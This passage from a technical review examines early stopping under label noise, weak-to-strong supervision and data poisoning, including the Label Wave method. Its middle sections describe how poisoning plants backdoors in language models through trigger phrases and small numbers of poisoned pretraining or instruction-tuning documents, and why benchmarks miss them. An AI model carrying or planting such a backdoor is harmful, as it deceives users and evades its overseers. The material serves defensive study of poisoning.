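where $R_{\text{noisy}}$ is the lowest noisy error in the run, and $\eta_{\max}$ and $\eta_{\min}$ are the probabilities of the most and least likely label flips. It assumes that the true label is certain and that the noise has the same pattern for every class. If 40% of each class's labels flip to one other class and the best noisy accuracy is 50%, the bound is 33 points. Toner and Storkey found that neural networks typically lost less than one point, so the bound doesn't explain why noisy stopping works as well as it does.

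With other models, selecting by noisy accuracy can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Toner and Storkey generated 2,000 data points in three classes, flipped about 42% of the labels to the next class and trained decision trees of increasing depth. The depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 points below the best. A small neural network trained on the same data reached its highest clean and noisy accuracies at almost the same epoch.

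They offer a partial explanation. If every type of mistake becomes rarer up to some epoch and more common after it, then clean and noisy accuracy both peak at that epoch, however heavily each type counts. To test this, they trained a network on three of the MNIST digits with asymmetric noise and tracked two types of mistake separately. One was rarest at epoch 5 and the other at epoch 6. A five-class version of CIFAR gave a similar result. This fits the account of memorisation in the first section, since a network that starts to fit incidental details should begin to make mistakes of every type. Still, two small experiments don't establish that all types of mistake start becoming more common at the same time under every kind of noise.

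### Noisy stopping in practice

Toner and Storkey's main experiment covers ten noisy datasets. Four are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, and four are the same datasets with asymmetric noise. In the last two, the noise varies between inputs. They trained networks for 100 to 150 epochs with cross-entropy and five losses meant to resist label noise. Noisy stopping used a patience of 10 epochs on a noisy validation set, and clean stopping did the same with correct validation labels. They compared both with training to the end. They measured accuracy on clean test data and repeated everything three times.

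| Dataset and loss | Noisy stopping | Clean stopping | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric noise, cross-entropy | 88.43% | 88.34% | 34.18% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric noise, cross-entropy | 83.59% | 83.59% | 84.49% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric noise, forward-corrected cross-entropy | 84.56% | 85.35% | 89.62% |
| EMNIST, labels partly from a weak classifier, squared error | 53.93% | 75.10% | 76.33% |

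The MNIST result is impressive because 80% of the labels were redrawn at random. Forward correction, in the third row, adjusts the loss using the known noise probabilities. Overall, Toner and Storkey report that noisy stopping matched clean stopping in 93% of the 60 settings and beat no stopping in 75%.

"Matched" is a generous description in some cases. A result counts as a match when noisy stopping has the higher mean or when the two "±" intervals overlap, and overlap is more likely when a result is very unstable because its interval is wide. On EMNIST, the noisy result of 53.93 ± 27.93% counts as a match even though the means differ by 21 points.

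No stopping has the higher mean in 16 settings. Six of them are on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, where it has the higher mean with every loss, and most of the others are on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST. Clean stopping also has a lower mean than no stopping in 15 of the 16, so the noisy validation labels are unlikely to be the main cause. A rule that could choose among all epochs would do at least about as well as no stopping, since it could choose the final epoch. At least where the gaps are large, the patience probably ended training before the best epoch. Toner and Storkey warn of a related problem at noise rates around 5%, where clean accuracy can fall and then climb to a second, higher peak that a short patience misses.

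A defender with enough computing power can avoid this by training to the planned end, saving every checkpoint and then choosing the one with the best noisy validation score. Chen and colleagues did this in runs of 200 epochs, using 5,000 held-out noisy examples from CIFAR-10 and training a large image network three times per setting. With cross-entropy and 40% asymmetric noise, the chosen checkpoint averaged 89.07% clean test accuracy, against 79.47% for the last epoch. Toner and Storkey found that early stopping did worse than training to the end under the same type and rate of noise. The two teams' training set-ups differ, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that the patience setting, rather than the noisy labels, made early stopping do worse.

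Choosing an epoch with mislabelled validation data helped most when accuracy had collapsed by the end of training. At 60% symmetric noise, a method based on mutual information had an accuracy of 11.68% at the last epoch, compared with 79.38% at the epoch chosen using noisy validation data. There was little to gain with generalised cross-entropy, a robust loss. At 40% symmetric noise, its accuracy was 92.72% at the last epoch and 92.53% at the chosen one.

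Chen and colleagues also tested real label errors on Clothing1M, using either 14,000 clean or 14,000 noisy validation examples. With cross-entropy, the checkpoint chosen on clean examples scored 68.99% and the one chosen on noisy examples scored 69.12%. With DivideMix, the scores were 74.65% and 74.18%. These results are encouraging, but the last epochs scored within about a point of the chosen ones, so even a poor choice of epoch would have made little difference.

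Their paper also gives a guarantee for small validation sets. With 1,000 noisy examples, there is a 99% probability that the true noisy accuracy of a model fixed in advance is at most 4.8 points below its validation score. For the best of 200 checkpoints, the same argument gives 7.0 points. The bound is cautious, and the comparison on shared examples above is a better guide to choosing an epoch.

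The class-preserving condition seems to matter in practice. Toner and Storkey raised the noise rate on MNIST with asymmetric noise and on Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise. Noisy and clean stopping gave nearly the same accuracy until the noise was no longer class-preserving, at 33% and 90% respectively, and then diverged immediately. This is hard to reconcile with one of their main results, in which cross-entropy with noisy stopping reached 73% on CIFAR-100 with a stated asymmetric noise rate of 60%. Each affected label moves to one specific related class, so at that rate the wrong class would be more common than the right one. The actual rate was probably lower, and the result shouldn't count as evidence that noisy stopping works under such noise.

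Theoretical analysis of the training process supports similar advice. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) identifies a moment early in training when every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2 and every mislabelled example has a loss of at least log 2. The paper recommends using validation accuracy to find that moment in practice. Neither this analysis nor the experiments above cover deliberately poisoned data or images that belong to none of the listed classes.

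### When a weaker model supplies the labels

Many labels come from hand-written rules or another model, and both make systematic mistakes. A model that labels sarcastic reviews as positive will do so in both the training and validation sets. For those reviews, the wrong label is the most likely one, so the noise isn't class-preserving.

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) compares early stopping on noisy and clean validation sets for BERT, a pretrained language model. The results often differed by less than half a point when uniform noise was below 60%, or when noise that flips each class to a single other class was below 40%. At higher rates, the difference reached 2.14 points. It was generally larger for Yorùbá and Hausa text labelled by weak supervision, which uses automatic sources such as rules instead of human annotators.

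Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a harder version of the problem at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples and then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They wanted to know how far a strong "student" can surpass a weak "supervisor", as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

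$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%.

On 22 text classification tasks, Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs and stopped according to accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping on the correct test labels instead gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than this, and about 15 points higher than the model at the end of training. Stopping on weak labels therefore gave only about a third of the benefit of stopping on correct ones. In the example with a 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, the missing 10 points of PGR would be 3 points of accuracy. Stopping on the correct test labels is equivalent to reporting peak accuracy, and Burns and colleagues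 describe it as cheating and don't offer it as a method.

Weak validation labels miss much of the overfitting because they contain the same kinds of mistakes that the student learns from its supervisor. When the gap in size between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. It had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising individual labels can't be the main cause. The student was learning the supervisor's mistakes as a general pattern. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student would match 70% of the weak validation labels, while a student that copied the supervisor exactly would match all of them and have a PGR of zero. Weak labels can reveal that the student is fitting quirks of particular training examples, but copying the supervisor's mistakes raises the student's score on them.

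The choice of epoch matters less in some of Burns and colleagues' settings. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training, so there was little reason to stop early. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using correct labels to decide when to stop typically gave a PGR only about 5 points higher than training to the end. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the training loss that encourages the student to be confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. On the text tasks, when the models differed greatly in size, this term reduced the benefit of choosing the stopping point with correct labels rather than weak ones from about 15 points of PGR to about 5.

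Later theory broadly supports training briefly on weak labels but doesn't give developers a way to find the right stopping point. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the student shouldn't be trained for too long. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, there is an early stopping time at which the student fits every correctly labelled training example while its training loss is still large. The formula for that time depends on properties of the data distribution that a developer wouldn't normally know. The paper also notes that early stopping isn't strictly necessary in its setting, where the training set is finite.

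*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its framework, both the original strong model and the weak labels are biased, and brief training produces a mixture of the two. Even with unlimited data, this mixture won't generally converge on the right answer, because nothing ensures that the two biases cancel. If so, the labels limit even the best epoch of such a run.

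Another option is to improve the labels first. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) proposes discarding examples on which the weak model gives inconsistent answers, and label accuracy rose as the filter became stricter. A developer could filter a validation set in the same way, which would remove mistakes on examples that the weak model answers inconsistently. Its consistent mistakes would remain, and those are the most likely to mislead early stopping.

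Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that some choices are impossible without correct labels. They study how to weight several weak supervisors for one student, using squared error. In one of their examples, each of two supervisors produces the same outputs in two possible worlds that differ only in the truth. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other, so even unlimited unlabelled data can't show which weights are best. A limited number of clean labels can, because the choice depends on only a small part of what is unknown.

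Their result is about supervisors, but similar reasoning applies to checkpoints. Labelling images on which two checkpoints agree doesn't help show which is better, so a defender who can pay for a few expert labels should use them on images where the two disagree. In the earlier example, the better checkpoint alone was right on 6% of images and the other alone on 4%. A hundred correct labels for images on which they disagree would rank the worse checkpoint higher about 2% of the time, which is nearly as reliable as 5,000 labels with 60% symmetric noise. The defender would need about 1,000 unlabelled images to find the hundred, and would first have to narrow the run down to a few candidate epochs.

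Research on weak supervision often assumes a clean validation set. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) follows what it describes as standard practice and assumes a small one for early stopping and tuning, because weak labels can differ arbitrarily from the truth. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) question whether this is the best use of such data. They found that existing methods relied heavily on the clean validation examples and that training on those examples directly was much more efficient. Training on even five clean examples per class removed most of the methods' advantage.

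## Why early stopping fails under deliberate poisoning

Early stopping copes with random label noise because fitting the wrong labels in the training set doesn't help a model match the wrong labels in the validation set. A defender can't count on this when an attacker chooses the corruption. The attacker can put the same misleading pattern in both sets, limit the damage to inputs that the validation set doesn't contain, or design poison that takes effect before the defender is likely to stop. Stopping early has still weakened some attacks, but in those experiments the defender couldn't have worked out when to stop from her own data.

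### A validation split with the same poison in it

A defender who collects images from one source and sets aside a random tenth for validation also sets aside about a tenth of the poisoned images. In the availability attack from the first section, the held-out images contain the same faint class patterns as the training images, so a network that relies on those patterns also scores well on the held-out images.

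Once the network can confidently predict the label from the pattern alone, the cross-entropy loss provides little further training signal for recognising the objects. Clean accuracy then stalls, and it can fall with further training as the network's layers adapt to the patterns.

Suppose a checkpoint follows the pattern on a share q of the poisoned images and is always right when it does. On the rest it goes by the object, and is right with probability a, which is also its clean accuracy. Its accuracy on held-out poisoned images is then

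$$V = q + (1-q)\,a = 1 - (1-q)(1-a).$$

V can rise while a falls, as long as q rises fast enough. The following numbers are invented to show how this misleads a defender:

| Epoch | Follows the pattern (q) | Clean accuracy (a) | Accuracy on held-out poisoned images (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 45% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% | 77.5% |
| 20 | 90% | 35% | 93.5% |
| 60 | 99% | 20% | 99.2% |

Early stopping would keep the checkpoint from epoch 60, which performs worst of the four on clean images. The validation curve would look like that of a very successful run. The weak labels described in the previous section can mislead a defender in the same way.

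The ranking is less misleading if only part of the source is poisoned. With these checkpoints, epoch 60 would still beat epoch 5 on the held-out images if more than about 62% of them carried a pattern. With less poison than that, the network would also have more clean images to learn from, so clean accuracy probably wouldn't fall as far. A defender with a second source that the attacker couldn't reach should validate on that one, since a checkpoint that relies on the patterns would do badly there.

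In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) argue that attacks on a model's overall performance are easier to defend against than targeted attacks, because a targeted attack leaves overall behaviour unchanged and the victim doesn't know the target. This seems right for a defender with trusted data, who would see clean accuracy fall. But a defender whose only validation data come from the poisoned source can't see that fall, so an attack on overall performance may be just as hard to notice as a targeted one.

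### Attacks that don't change clean accuracy

Trusted data don't help a defender choose an epoch if the attack leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged. Huang and colleagues wanted a network to classify one photo of a bird as a dog. They altered some of the dog images, a small share of the training set, too slightly for a person to notice and left the labels correct. They trained a 20-layer image network on three versions of CIFAR-10 that differed only in how much of the data was altered. For each version, they did 72 runs of 200 epochs with different random seeds.

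They tracked accuracy on the training and validation sets and also the attacker's loss, which depends only on the target photo. This loss is positive when the network correctly classifies the photo as a bird and negative when it misclassifies it as a dog.

| Share of training images altered | Validation accuracy | Attacker's loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 80% | about 12 |
| 0.5% | about 80% | around 0 |
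| 5% | about 80% | about −6 |

The validation curves for the three versions were indistinguishable throughout training, as were the training curves. One should expect this from an attack on a single image. If the target were among 10,000 validation images, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by 0.01 points, far less than the standard error of 0.4 points.

The attacker's loss separated the three versions clearly, but it fluctuated a lot between training steps and between models. At 0.5% poisoning, where it hovered around zero, two nearby checkpoints could easily give the target photo different labels while having the same validation accuracy. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained 300 networks with different seeds on the same poisoned data, and about half misclassified the target. In such cases, a defender who picks a checkpoint by validation accuracy avoids a compromised model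 only by luck. She can't calculate the attacker's loss because she doesn't know which photo is the target.

Backdoors affect more inputs, but validation sets rarely contain those inputs. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) poisoned a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, to make it label any text that mentioned a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film, as positive. They added up to 50 poisoned examples to a training set of 67,439. With 50 examples that contained the film title, the classifier labelled every negative test sentence about the film as positive. With 50 examples that never mentioned the title, and were therefore harder to find, it mislabelled 49% of them. Validation accuracy was 94.8% without poison and never fell by more than 0.1 points with it.

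Wallace and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy peaked, so these attacks succeeded despite ordinary early stopping. A validation set might contain a few reviews that mention the film title that triggers the backdoor, but if 5 of 10,000 examples did, even a backdoor that worked every time would lower validation accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

### Poison that works early in training

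Early stopping is effective against label noise because networks tend to learn shared patterns first. The same tendency can make it fail against deliberate poisoning, where the poison may be a faint pattern that thousands of images share. A network could learn such a pattern in the first few epochs, perhaps before it can recognise the objects, so even a very early checkpoint may not be safe.

An attacker can also design poison to work against partly trained networks. Huang and colleagues found that poison tuned against a single network suited that network at that epoch and failed on newly trained ones. They therefore tuned it against 24 networks at different epochs, so that it would push a model towards the wrong answer at any stage of training. Wallace and colleagues also tuned their poison against several models that had stopped training at different epochs.

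Both methods show that an attacker can take the stage of training into account. An attacker who expected early stopping could presumably give more weight to the early epochs, though this might make the poison somewhat weaker later on. The results aren't direct evidence that poison can work against a defender who stops very early, because neither method singles out the early epochs and Huang and colleagues trained their victim models for the full 200 epochs.

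### Attacks that early stopping weakened

The best evidence for early stopping comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks written as instructions, and developers often collect the examples from outside contributors. Wan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, and included 100 poisoned examples with the name "James Bond" as the trigger. They measured poison effectiveness as how often the model labelled negative texts containing the name as positive, averaged over 13 tasks it was not trained on.

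They normally trained for ten epochs. The following table compares this with three defences:

| Training | Poison effectiveness | Validation accuracy compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs | 92.8% | – |
| Two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% lower |
| Ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% lower |
| Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, then retraining | 35.2% | 3.0% lower |

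Stopping after two epochs worked because the model learned the regular tasks faster than it learned the poison. Poisoning changed most between the third and sixth epochs, after most of the gain in validation accuracy. Wan and colleagues describe the poisoned examples as outliers in the training data, which take longer to learn. The true effect of the poison after two epochs may also have been smaller than 21.4%, because an unpoisoned model would presumably mislabel some of these texts too.

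The last defence in the table also depends on the choice of checkpoint. It trains a first model on the suspect data, uses that model to measure the loss on each example, and removes the examples with the highest loss. Wan and colleagues used a checkpoint from epoch 2, and the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss contained half of the poison. With the checkpoint from epoch 6, they would have had to remove 53.2% of the training set to catch half of the poison, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples and their loss was low. With the model before fine-tuning, the figure was 22.4%, because the loss was high on every example. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't tell which of these checkpoints to use.

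Wallace and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their review classifier. When the poisoned examples contained the film title, the attack's success rate rose gradually during training, while validation accuracy rose much faster and then mostly levelled off. They concluded that stopping earlier than usual is a moderate defence that sacrifices some accuracy.

Early stopping has also weakened attacks on image models trained without labels. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attack on contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar outputs for two random crops of the same image. The attack adds images to the unlabelled data so that classifiers later built on the network mislabel certain inputs. Training either the network or the classifier for fewer epochs made the attack less successful but lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning the poisoned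 network on clean images reduced the attack's success without this loss, but it needed a large clean set. A defender who had one would probably gain more by training on it than by using it to pick an epoch.

### Why this doesn't tell a defender when to stop

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger or the target, so they could measure how well the attack worked at every epoch. Wallace and colleagues point out that a defender who is unaware of the attack can't do this, and so has no good way to decide how early to stop.

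Validation accuracy leads a defender to choose the wrong checkpoint. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, it was 4.5% higher after ten epochs than after two, so a defender who used it to choose between these checkpoints would take the later one, where the poison was 92.8% effective. Poisoning may not cause the later fall in accuracy that, under label noise, would send the defender back to an earlier checkpoint. Early stopping with a short patience would end the run only once accuracy had levelled off, and the model might already have learned the poison by then.

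She could instead decide in advance to stop early as a precaution, which Wan and colleagues call a judgment call. Suppose the probability of an attack like theirs is P, and a fully effective backdoor would be as bad for her as losing L points of accuracy. Treating the 4.5% as percentage points, stopping after two epochs loses 4.5 points of accuracy and reduces the expected damage by P × L × (0.928 − 0.214). Stopping early is worthwhile only if P × L exceeds about 6.3 points. If P is 1%, a backdoor would have to be as bad as losing 630 points of accuracy, or more than six times as bad as going from a perfect model to one that is always wrong. That could be reasonable for a model that approves payments, but probably not for one that sorts film reviews.

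This calculation also overstates how well early stopping works, because it assumes that the defender knows how effective the poison will be after two epochs. The 21.4% comes from one trigger, one model size and 100 poisoned examples. The model had processed those examples 200 times after two epochs, compared with 1,000 times after ten. An attacker who inserted 500 examples would reach 1,000 in two epochs. Seeing 500 examples twice may not have the same effect as seeing 100 examples ten times, but Wan and colleagues found that more poisoned examples generally made the attack more effective. They also found that larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same level of poisoning. A stopping point that was safe in one experiment could therefore be too late for a larger model or an attacker who inserts more examples.

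### How poison takes hold in language-model pretraining

Wan and colleagues trained for ten passes over a small dataset. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, typically makes only about one pass over a huge collection of text, so a checkpoint there is a copy of the weights saved partway through that pass.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how backdoors take hold. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. They measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably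 degraded.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoors took hold at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, most clearly with 500 documents. At any stage, the models had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text, so the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data.

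The earlier pattern therefore holds in part. The attack gets stronger as training continues, so a sufficiently early checkpoint should be less affected. Souly and colleagues didn't test early stopping as a defence, but their results give a rough idea of what it would sacrifice. Suppose only the number of poisoned documents matters, and the model learns the backdoor after seeing between 100 and 250 of them. If the training text contains 250, spread evenly, this happens between 40% of the way through the run and the end. With 500, it happens between 20% and 50%. A defender who wanted to be safe from 500 documents might have to discard four fifths of the training, without knowing whether the number was 500, 5,000 or zero. Pretraining usually keeps improving a model until late in the run, so the loss would be far larger than Wan and colleagues' 4.5%.

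Stopping a run partway helps only because the model hasn't yet read some of the poison, so planning a shorter run that includes all of it doesn't give the same protection. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller sizes of model on half and on double the usual amount of text, keeping the amount of poison the same. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in all of these runs.

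Models also seem to be vulnerable to poisoning at every stage of pretraining. Souly and colleagues took three checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through its original training on clean text. They trained each one on a few batches of poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. With the same learning rate, all three had a high attack success rate after four batches.

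Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal this backdoor either. Souly and colleagues trained one checkpoint on five poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones, then compared it with the original model on eight standard tests. No score differed by more than one percentage point, and some were slightly higher for the poisoned model. These tests would have given a developer no reason to avoid the poisoned checkpoint.

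In some of their experiments, a later checkpoint was safer than an earlier one. When they fine-tuned a chat model on poisoned data and then on clean data, the clean data eventually removed the backdoor, and the attack success rate fell to almost zero after 100,000 examples. Further pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. The safer checkpoint therefore depends on where the poison is in the training order. An earlier one is probably safer if the defender shuffles all her data together, because the poison is then spread through the whole run, while a later one is probably safer if the poison came in an earlier stage of training.

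A late checkpoint can also make a surviving backdoor harder to find. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger, which a tester might have noticed by accident. Clean training quickly removed these mistaken switches, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Souly and colleagues note that this gives an attacker a reason to place poison early in training.

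### When validation accuracy can guide early stopping

The table pairs types of corruption with the validation data a defender might have. "Informative" means the validation score helps her avoid the harm, not just find an accurate model.

| Type of corruption | Validation data the defender has | Is early stopping informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Correct labels | Yes |
| Random label noise | Labels with the same kind of noise | Usually, if the true label is still the most common one for each input |
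| Systematic mistakes by a weaker model | Labels from the same model | Partly: it can show overfitting to single examples, but rewards copying the mistakes |
| Availability poisoning | A split of the poisoned data | No, and it can favour the worst epochs |
| Availability poisoning | Trusted data | Yes, although even the best epoch may be poor |
| Targeted poisoning | Trusted data without the target | No |
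| Backdoor | Trusted data without the trigger | No: stopping early may weaken the attack, but the score doesn't show when to stop |
| Targeted poisoning or backdoor | Trusted data plus correctly labelled examples of the target or trigger | Yes, but the defender has to know what the attacker chose |

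## Choosing an epoch from the training run alone

Holding out validation data leaves fewer examples to train on, and if the held-out labels are misleading, the defender may still keep a bad checkpoint. Some methods for label noise need no validation set because they look for signs of memorisation in the training run.

The simplest sign of when to stop is training error. With 40% label noise, a model that matched every correct label and no wrong ones would have a training error of 40%. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who knows the noise rate should stop when training error reaches it. This rule would have worked well for the small networks that Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained on MNIST in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. With 40% symmetric noise, training error was 40.9% at epoch 5, and clean test accuracy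 peaked at epoch 4.9 on average.

CIFAR-10 is harder, and a network starts to fit its wrong labels before learning all the correct ones. In the illustrative run from the first section, training error reaches 40% at about epoch 48, after clean accuracy has dropped from 81% to about 76%. The developer also rarely knows the noise rate. *FedEFC* (2025), which trains a shared model across many devices that don't pool their data, instead monitors training accuracy on the noisy labels for signs of instability. The developer still has to set the instability threshold and the patience.

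### How Label Wave works

Label Wave, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, needs neither a noise rate nor held-out data. It measures how much the network's predictions on the training set change from one epoch to the next:

1. Train for one epoch and record the predicted class of every training example.
2. Count the examples whose predicted class differs from the one an epoch earlier. Yuan and colleagues call this count the prediction changes, $PC_t = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,t-1}]$.
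3. Average the count over the last k epochs.
4. If the average is the lowest so far, save the checkpoint and reset a counter to zero. Otherwise add one to the counter.
5. When the counter reaches the patience, stop and return the saved checkpoint.

The count doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels affect it only by changing what the network learns. The invented series below shows the procedure on 50,000 training images, with k = 3 and a patience of 3.

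| Epoch | Predictions that changed | Average over 3 epochs | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21,000 | – | – |
| 3 | 15,000 | – | – |
| 4 | 11,400 | 15,800 | 0 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 11,800 | 0 |
| 6 | 9,600 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 7 | 7,500 | 8,700 | 0 |
| 8 | 6,900 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 9 | 7,800 | 7,400 | 0 |
| 10 | 8,700 | 7,800 | 1 |
| 11 | 9,900 | 8,800 | 2 |
| 12 | 11,100 | 9,900 | 3 |

Training ends after epoch 12, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 9. The small rise at epoch 6 is a random fluctuation, but without smoothing and with a patience of 1, training would have stopped there and the developer would have kept the checkpoint from epoch 5. However, an average over the last k epochs lags by about (k − 1)/2 epochs. Here the raw count is lowest at epoch 8, one epoch before the smoothed count.

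### Why memorisation disturbs other predictions

The number of images that switch class falls at first because the network is settling on general patterns. Yuan and colleagues found that this number started to rise at about the epoch where test error was lowest. They attribute the rise to the network generalising from the mislabelled examples and so learning overly complex, wrong patterns.

The cat photo labelled "ship" from the first section shows how this could happen. The network fits that label using a background detail that other cat photos share, so its predictions for some of them also switch to "ship". Later updates on those photos' own labels return the predictions to "cat", and fitting the next mislabelled photo changes the predictions for a different group. The count therefore includes many correctly labelled images as well as the mislabelled ones.

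Some measurements support this, including one in which the network stably predicted fewer than half of the correctly labelled training images after the peak. But Yuan and colleagues used a strict test, counting a prediction as stable only if it was correct in eight epochs in a row. If mistakes were independent between epochs, a network that got 91% of the images right in each epoch would get fewer than half right in all eight. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found that mislabelled training images switched class about twice as often as correctly labelled ones on a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% human labelling errors. At that ratio, correctly labelled images would still account for about 43% of all switches.

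Late in training, the count falls again as the network fits each label separately, so Label Wave uses the first local minimum rather than the lowest value in the run. If a network matches 99% of its training labels in two successive epochs, at most 2% of its predictions, or 1,000 of 50,000 images, can have changed between them. This is far below the minimum of 7,400 in the table, but by then the network has memorised almost every wrong label.

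The late fall also makes a long patience risky. In ordinary early stopping, extra patience mostly just uses more computing time. In Label Wave, a patience that outlasts the rise would let the run reach the second fall, and the algorithm would then save a checkpoint that had memorised the noise.

### How close the chosen model comes to the peak

Yuan and colleagues compared the accuracy of the model Label Wave chose with the peak accuracy, across different types of noise, datasets, networks and optimisers. The chosen model was almost always within 1 point of the peak. With symmetric noise between 20% and 80%, the gap ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 points. On Clothing1M it was 0.44 points, and on three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 it was between 0.18 and 0.33 points.

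Two of the paper's results can't be right as printed, because no checkpoint can beat the maximum of its own run. With a learning rate of 0.01, the paper gives 80.38% for Label Wave and 80.08% for the peak, and with a batch size of 64 it gives 80.59% and 80.23%. These figures probably come from different runs or contain a mistake, but they are only a small part of the evidence.

The comparison with validation sets looks even better for Label Wave. The following results are for an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise:

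| How the epoch was chosen | Images used for training | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on 30% of the data | 35,000 | 77.38% |
| Validation on 20% | 40,000 | 78.94% |
| Validation on 10% | 45,000 | 79.93% |
| Validation on 5% | 47,500 | 80.29% |
| Label Wave | 50,000 | 81.61% |
| Peak accuracy (uses the test labels) | 50,000 | 81.76% |

Label Wave also beat 5% validation by 0.2 to 2.0 points for the six other training methods that Yuan and colleagues tried on this data. But each row in the table differs from the others in both how the developer chose the epoch and how many images she trained on.

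Other results in the same paper let us roughly separate the two effects. When Yuan and colleagues ran Label Wave on only 40,000 training images, it reached between 79.4% and 79.7% in three tests of what appears to be the same set-up. Validation on 20% of the data also leaves 40,000 images for training, and it scored 78.94%. The extra training data therefore accounts for about 2 points of Label Wave's 2.7-point lead over validation, and a better choice of epoch accounts for 0.4 to 0.8. With five runs each, the gain from choosing a better epoch is within about two standard errors of zero.

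It is also unclear whether the validation labels were correct. Yuan and colleagues describe adding label noise only to the 40,000 training images, which suggests that the held-out labels were correct, but they justify the method by arguing that validation data is unreliable. If the labels were correct, matching the performance obtained with them without using any held-out data would be impressive.

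In a more direct test of selection, they took subsets of 250 to 16,000 training images and used each subset either as a validation set or to count prediction changes. They then measured how well each score ranked the checkpoints by true test accuracy, and report that prediction changes ranked them better.

*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) reports a less favourable result for a different signal, based on the alignment between training examples' gradients and the network's weights. When every method used the same number of training examples, a 10% validation set beat both this signal and a 1% validation set. The signal was still competitive with the 1% set, so its usefulness doesn't come only from the extra training data it allows.

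Someone with spare computing power can get most of the benefit of the extra training data without Label Wave. She can hold out 10% of her noisy examples, use them to find the best epoch, and then retrain on all the examples for that many epochs. The best epoch may shift a little with the larger training set, but accuracy usually changes slowly near the peak. Yuan and colleagues don't report a comparison between Label Wave and this procedure, which would be a fairer test of their method than the comparisons in the table.

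### Setting k and the patience

Label Wave needs no clean labels to run, but someone has to choose k and the patience. Yuan and colleagues tested several values of k by measuring the correlation between the smoothed count and test accuracy. The correlation was −0.86 without smoothing, −0.96 with k = 3 and −0.94 with k = 10. Some smoothing helps, and the exact amount seems to matter little on that data. But choosing k = 3 because of this result would mean using clean test labels.

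Baygorrea and Gomes had the same problem when they tested stopping rules on their MNIST networks. They re-implemented Label Wave in nine versions, with k set to 1, 3 or 5 and a patience of 3, 5 or 10. To choose a rule, they ranked these nine and seven others by clean accuracy on half of the test set. They point out that they needed clean labels to find the winning rule, even though the rule itself uses none. They didn't try choosing a rule with noisy labels.

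The right settings also depend on how fast the network learns. In these small networks, clean accuracy peaked at around epoch 4 with 60% noise and epoch 3 with 80%. A five-epoch average isn't complete until epoch 5, so it can't identify the best epoch in either case. The original algorithm lets a developer count changes after any number of training steps, including several times per epoch, but she would have to know in advance that her network learns this quickly.

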